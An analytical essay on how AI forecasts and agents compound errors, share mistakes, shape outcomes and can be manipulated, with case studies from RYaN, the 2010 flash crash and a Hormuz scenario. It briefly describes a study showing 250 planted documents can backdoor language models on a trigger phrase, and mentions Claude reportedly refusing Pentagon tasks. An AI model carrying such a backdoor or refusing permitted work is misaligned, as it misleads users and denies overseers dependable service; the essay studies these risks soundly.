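Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains why the majority upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, but the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited tasks that Claude had reportedly refused to perform, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

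By that reasoning, the government could treat almost any AI supplier as a risk, because they all train their models and most send updates. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign suppliers to cover any contractor. It also warned that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

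The Pentagon's position is also partly reasonable. Voters didn't choose Anthropic to decide what their armed forces may do, and people could die if a model refuses a task in combat. But without the company's restrictions, the main limits on these uses are the Pentagon's own policies, which it can rewrite, and general laws on war and surveillance that mostly predate this technology. Congress could set legal limits for both the military and its suppliers. Until it does, a supplier's restrictions will last only as long as the Pentagon accepts them or has no good alternative.

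On 18 November the government asked the full court not to rehear the case, saying it raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case anyway, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it.

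## How errors and misuse compound

Checking recommendations one at a time does little against errors that build on each other. A plan may depend on ten forecasts, any of which could be wrong, and different forecasters may all make the same mistake. A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, and automated systems can react to one another before anyone intervenes. Some people will also cause such errors deliberately.

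### Long chains

Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of going right. If the steps fail independently, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that even at 99% per step, a plan with 69 steps is more likely to fail than to succeed.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) shows that AI agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks match a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person. At that rate, an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks, and would reach 90% only on tasks of about nine minutes. Ord doesn't know whether this holds for other kinds of work.

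How much errors compound over longer tasks probably depends on the kind of work. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten openly available models 23,392 times and gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks that take two hours or more. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

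Multiplying the chances is also too pessimistic if someone can repair an error before the next step:

| Share of errors caught and repaired at each step | Chance that all ten steps end up right |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Half | 78% |
| 80% | 90% |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* finds that success on long tasks depends mainly on how often errors are detected and repaired. It also cites a study of 2,518 runs in which agents rarely caught their own mistakes, so the checks should come from outside the agent. A central bank has a natural check because its board meets again within weeks and can reverse its decision, but nobody can undo a missile strike.

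Several checks protect well only if they fail independently. An analyst's note, Maven and a civilian-harm review could each have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, but none did. Three independent checks that each miss 30% of errors would together miss only 2.7%. But if the people responsible for each check assume that another check has covered the problem, nearly every error could get through.

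### Shared mistakes

Averaging several forecasts works like averaging the trees in a random forest, so it helps less when the errors are alike. With n equally accurate forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ, the share of the error variance that remains is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

Averaging ten independent forecasts cuts the error variance to 10% of a single forecast's, which reduces the typical error by 68%. If the forecasts' errors correlate at 0.6, the variance falls only to 64% and the typical error falls by only 20%.

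*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2025) found that the errors of models forecasting American COVID-19 case numbers had an average correlation of about 0.60. The official combination of 28 models had a typical error of 66% of a naive forecast's, compared with 67% for the best single model and 87% for the median one. If all 28 had been as accurate as the median model, the formula for averaging correlated forecasts would predict about 68%, close to the actual 66%. The combination was still useful, because nobody could have known in advance which model would be best.

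But Dudley and Eisenberg overstate how much independence would have helped. They calculate that averaging 28 independent models, each only 5% better than the naive forecast, would have produced an error 97% smaller than the naive forecast's. Averaging divides the variance by 28 but the typical error only by the square root of 28, so the correct figure is about 82%.

Language models seem to share mistakes too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 Metaculus questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the models function as "a single oracle with noise".

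That overstates the problem, because part of the correlation is luck. If two models both give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, both miss by 0.6, even if they reached that number in different ways. On the same questions, the human crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 and the models averaged about 0.175. If the crowd's remaining error was all luck, luck would produce a correlation of about 0.5 between the models. The rest probably comes from shared mistakes, or from news that the crowd had seen and the models had not.

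Exam questions give cleaner evidence because the right answer doesn't depend on luck. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would make people agree too. But the mistakes of more accurate models were also more alike, even when different companies had built the models, so the problem may grow as models improve.

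A majority vote among models can be less accurate than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. In Csaszar and colleagues' live test on Kickstarter projects, a combination of all 20 language models also did worse than the best one.

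### Do independent models help?

The remedy is to combine forecasters that make different mistakes. Asking one model the same question repeatedly helps little. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of a system built on GPT-5.1 improved its Brier score by only 6.6%.

Mixing models works better. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team used four of the models. xAI's Grok 4 was only the third most accurate on its own, but removing it hurt the team most because its forecasts differed most from the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable. The researchers, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, chose the best team after seeing the outcomes, so its advantage would probably shrink on new questions.

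Varying the evidence that AI agents see may matter as much as varying the models. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion made groups of different models more accurate but didn't help groups made up of copies of the same model. Giving each agent its own documents also prevented herding.

Market prices could be another independent source, but studies disagree on how much AI forecasts add to them. On a set of heavily traded markets, *AIA Forecaster* did slightly worse than the market price, but a combination that gave the AI forecast about one-third of the weight beat both. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that leading models added almost nothing to the price. The results may differ because AIA Forecaster searches for news, while most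 entries in the ForecastBench study were plain models. Vaticinus did find that agents with research tools added somewhat more, but calls that result fragile.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when a traffic app reports a clear road and drivers fill it.

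Suppose firms invest more when the finance ministry forecasts high growth, so that

growth = 1 + 0.8 × forecast

If actual growth is 1 plus 0.8 times the forecast, a forecast of 5% comes true, because 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5. But if the ministry wrongly puts the constant at 0.6 instead of 1, it will calculate that the forecast that comes true is 3%, because 0.6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. With that forecast, actual growth is 1 + 0.8 × 3, or 3.4%. The ministry records an error of only 0.4 points, but growth is 1.6 points lower than it would have been with a forecast of 5%.

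The recorded miss is a poor guide to the damage. In each row below, a forecast of 5% would have come true, but the ministry forecasts 3%:

| Effect on growth of one extra point in the forecast | Actual growth | Recorded miss | Growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 4.8% | 1.8 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.5 points | 4.0% | 1.0 point | 1.0 point |
| 0.8 points | 3.4% | 0.4 points | 1.6 points |

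A bad forecast looks more accurate when the feedback is stronger. For GDP, the top row is probably the most realistic, since firms have many other reasons to invest. The response can be much stronger in a bank run, where a prediction that a bank will fail can make depositors withdraw their money.

Retraining on new data can correct the error, but slowly. If the ministry in the original example uses last year's growth as its forecast each year, its forecasts rise from 3% to 3.4% to 3.72% and approach 5%. Over the first five years, the country loses about 5.4 percentage points of growth in total.

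Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining eventually produces a stable model if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecast and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise the model may never stabilize. For example, suppose an army's model recommends whichever of two roads had fewer ambushes last month, and insurgents move to whichever road the convoys use. The model will alternate between the two roads and be wrong every month.

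The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that people's reactions to forecasts made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that at least one forecast will still come true after publication, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. In *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that a forecast can be stable, meaning that the data that follow never contradict it, without being the best one available. They compare stable forecasts to echo chambers. They also point out that a forecaster can reduce its errors either by learning how people behave or by steering them into behaving more predictably.

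Live scoring of forecasts works well when the forecast can't affect the outcome. American weather forecasters have had this kind of feedback for decades, and a 1977 study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found their rain probabilities well calibrated. Live scoring works less well when people react to the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecaster can pass strict calibration tests on outcomes it influences and still have the largest error of any model in its class. For example, if announcing a 50% chance of an event makes it happen half the time, the forecast is perfectly calibrated, but people learn nothing useful from it.

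A bank can measure how its interest rates affect defaults by giving some randomly chosen borrowers a lower rate and comparing the results. A finance ministry can't run that kind of experiment on a whole country, but it can publish how it expects people to react to its forecasts so that outside economists can challenge the assumption. There is little direct evidence that this prevents self-fulfilling forecasts.

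### RYaN and the war scare of 1983

Forecasts of an enemy attack can cause a more dangerous feedback loop, because preparing for an attack may look like preparing to launch one. In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, created a computer program to estimate the risk of an American nuclear first strike. *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, published in The National Interest, describes the program using a secret 1990 report by the US president's intelligence advisory board.

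According to that report, the program combined about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data. It scored Soviet power relative to American power, which was set at 100. Soviet officials considered their country safe at 60 or more and dangerously weak below 40. By 1984 the score had dropped to 45. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* says that the program partly shaped Soviet leaders' view of the balance of power.

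In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced a worldwide search for signs of an attack. The operation became known as RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 the KGB sent its London office a list of 20 tasks. Officers were to find out how much blood British blood banks held, watch the places where officials made nuclear decisions, and monitor the heads of churches and banks.

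These signs were reasonable to watch. In January 2022 American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies towards Ukraine, and Russia invaded a few weeks later. The KGB went wrong in how it collected and used the signs. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that his colleagues didn't believe the alarming signs they reported, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them.

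Officers might watch for 20 independent signs, each of which appears in 10% of ordinary months and 40% of months before an attack. In an ordinary month, they will see about two. If they report only those two, the odds of an attack will appear to rise 16-fold, because each sign is four times as common before an attack. But each of the 18 missing signs should lower the odds by a third, so counting all 20 should reduce the odds by a factor of about 92.

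Tension peaked in the autumn of 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. On 26 September a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm and waited for confirmation, but none came. The system had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches. In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that simulated the move to nuclear war, and some Soviet air units in Eastern Europe went on alert. Lt. Gen. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response.

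Historians disagree about how close this came to war. The 1990 report concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger". Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive in Washington, takes a similar view of RYaN. It cites notes from meetings between the KGB and the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, that suggest concern about a lack of "clear-headedness" over the programme.

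Schaefer, Jones and Fischer published 233 pages of translated Stasi documents in *Forecasting Nuclear War*. Many resemble a bureaucratic exercise more than a countdown to war, and some suggest that senior Stasi officials doubted RYaN would work. Simon Miles goes further in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), arguing that Able Archer never brought the two sides close to war. Another historian concludes that RYaN wasn't operational until 1984. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), from August of that year, gives this some support because it describes the KGB's system for detecting war preparations as new.

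So RYaN may have done little to cause the fear of 1983, but it was badly designed either way. Live scoring could have exposed this if the KGB had stated probabilities. If it had put the chance of an attack at 10% every month, and that estimate was right, there was only an 8% chance of two years passing without one, so two peaceful years would have been a good reason to lower the estimate. At 1% a month, it would have taken about 21 years to get equally strong evidence, so scoring does little to protect against exaggerated forecasts of very rare events.

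### When machines react to each other

Petrov had a few minutes to think, but automated systems can act in far less time. On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% in minutes and then rebounded, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) by the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators of futures and share trading.

An investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which track the value of large American companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High volume usually means plenty of buyers, but that afternoon much of it came from other programs passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch, traders exchanged 27,000 contracts. This trading raised the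 volume, which made the firm's program sell faster.

*The Flash Crash* reports, based on detailed trading records, that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, since they had traded the same way on the three previous days. They could still have made it worse, because behaviour that is harmless in a calm market can spread panic in a falling one.

A five-second pause in trading helped to end the flash crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-Mini contract at 2:45:28 p.m. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices stabilised, even though the original program kept selling for another six minutes. Regulators later introduced a five-minute trading pause for any covered share whose price moved 10% within five minutes.

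The recovery right after the pause is good evidence that a delay can work, though prices might have recovered without one. Badly designed pauses can backfire. China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they closed the market early on two days. Many investors had apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped.

The comparison with war holds only in part. A stock exchange can halt all trading at once, and exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the 2010 flash crash. CNAS (2018), a Washington think-tank, warns that battlefields have no circuit breakers and that a "flash war" would be much worse than a flash crash. However, ships and troops take time to move. Paul Scharre, a military analyst, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI is likely to be adopted fastest and most dangerously in cyberwarfare, which already moves at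 machine speed.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an enemy facing a fast automated force to hide, spread disinformation or attack that force's alliances, so AI could make a war longer and less decisive. The war with Iran fits this so far, since very fast targeting didn't end it quickly.

Speed could still be dangerous before any shots are fired. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how a government that fears losing a war within hours might let local commanders launch nuclear weapons, or might prepare to launch them as soon as it receives a warning. It also gives reasons to doubt this would happen, chiefly that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control of escalation. It predicts that countries confident they could strike back after a nuclear attack will take fewer risks with AI.

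Military versions of the circuit breaker are still proposals. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests automatic pauses for military AI, and the strategic stability article proposes an agreement on sharing information about autonomous systems, modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. A country that pauses alone may lose its ships while it waits, so a pause is easiest to accept when waiting carries little risk or both sides have agreed to pause.

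### Planted evidence and forecasts made to order

An opponent can also create errors deliberately. The British trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing, or placing orders one intends to cancel so that others see false supply or demand. American authorities said his orders contributed to the flash crash, though economists dispute how much. In war, decoy tanks and false radio traffic similarly mislead an enemy.

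Attackers can also corrupt a model's training data. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that planting 250 documents was enough to make language models produce nonsense whenever a secret phrase appeared. The number of documents needed hardly changed with the size of the model. It might be more difficult to make a model lean slightly towards one country's view of a crisis, but that bias would also be harder to notice than nonsense.

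Using several different models gives little protection against a planted article if all of them take it as input. A better defence is to look for signs that are hard to fake. Anyone can post a video of a convoy, but moving field hospitals takes thousands of people and is visible to several countries' satellites.

Officials can also distort their own organization's forecasts. In 1967 the American command in Vietnam insisted on leaving local militias out of the official estimate of enemy strength, which kept the total below 300,000. Its deputy commander, Gen. Creighton Abrams, warned in a cable that a higher number would lead the press to gloomy conclusions. A few months later the enemy launched the Tet Offensive across South Vietnam.

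Language models make this kind of selection easy because they can give different answers to the same question. If a model recommends a strike in one run out of five, an officer who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one such answer to show his commander, without falsifying anything. An automatic record of every request would reveal the other nine answers, but only if someone outside the officer's chain of command can read it.

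In economics, the equivalent remedy is to publish forecasts or have independent experts make them. Jeffrey Frankel, an economist at Harvard, found in 2011 that official growth forecasts in 33 countries were too optimistic on average, especially three years ahead. Chile's were not, and he credits its use of independent expert panels to estimate the long-run trend in growth and the price of copper, its main export. The result fits the idea that forecasts improve when forecasters don't need a particular answer, though one country isn't proof. Armed forces can't publish most of their forecasts, but they could file them with an independent office before a decision and have it score them afterwards.

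### Prediction markets and unequal access

Prediction markets give people a financial reason to forecast well, and sometimes a reason to interfere with the facts. Astral Codex Ten mentions gamblers who threatened journalists to make them hide information, though it describes such cases as rare. Exploiting the wording of the rules that settle a bet is more common.

A bet can also reveal a secret. In January 2026 an anonymous account on Polymarket reportedly turned about $32,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shortly before American forces captured him. A foreign intelligence service watching the price could have taken it as a warning.

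People can deliberately move a prediction market's price to mislead others. In 2025, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi tested this by placing random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money prediction site. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders were harder to manipulate, and in large real-money markets a manipulator must also be willing to lose a lot of money. The danger is greatest in small markets on obscure conflicts, where an AI agent that copies the price would present a manipulated number as its own forecast.

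Better forecasts may also mainly benefit those who get them first. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds have been the quickest buyers of AI forecasts. A founder of Preseen used AI to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, and his partner expects AI systems to dominate such sites soon. The main barrier for ordinary investors is that they lack the software to run hundreds of forecasts a week and trade on them before the price moves. Cost matters less, since Astral Codex Ten paid only about $8 for a forecast from another company's agent.

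### A scenario: false news from the Strait of Hormuz

The following scenario, with invented numbers, shows how an error could spread between war and the economy. A navy's warning system estimates a 5% chance of a clash in the Strait of Hormuz this week. Someone then posts fake videos of tankers hitting mines. The system treats such reports as four times as likely before a clash as at other times, so its estimate rises to 17%.

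Trading programs react to the same fake videos by buying oil, and the price jumps. The warning system also monitors the oil price, and treats a jump as three times as likely before a clash as at other times. Its estimate of the chance of a clash rises to 39%, even though the fake videos caused the jump.

The navy sends more ships, and the other side puts its missile crews on alert. Banks' forecasting agents read about the ships and raise their inflation forecasts. Because oil prices and inflation forecasts have risen, the central bank postpones an interest-rate cut, and firms put off investment. When growth weakens, the forecasters who predicted an oil shock appear to have been right.

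Part of this has already happened. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly once the agency denied the story.

In the scenario, a rule that counts evidence from the same source only once would keep the navy's estimate at 17%. Waiting a few hours before sending ships would give officers time to call the tankers' owners. The central bank is safer because its next meeting may be weeks away, and by then it should know that the videos were fake. But that discovery would come too late if the two navies had already started shooting.
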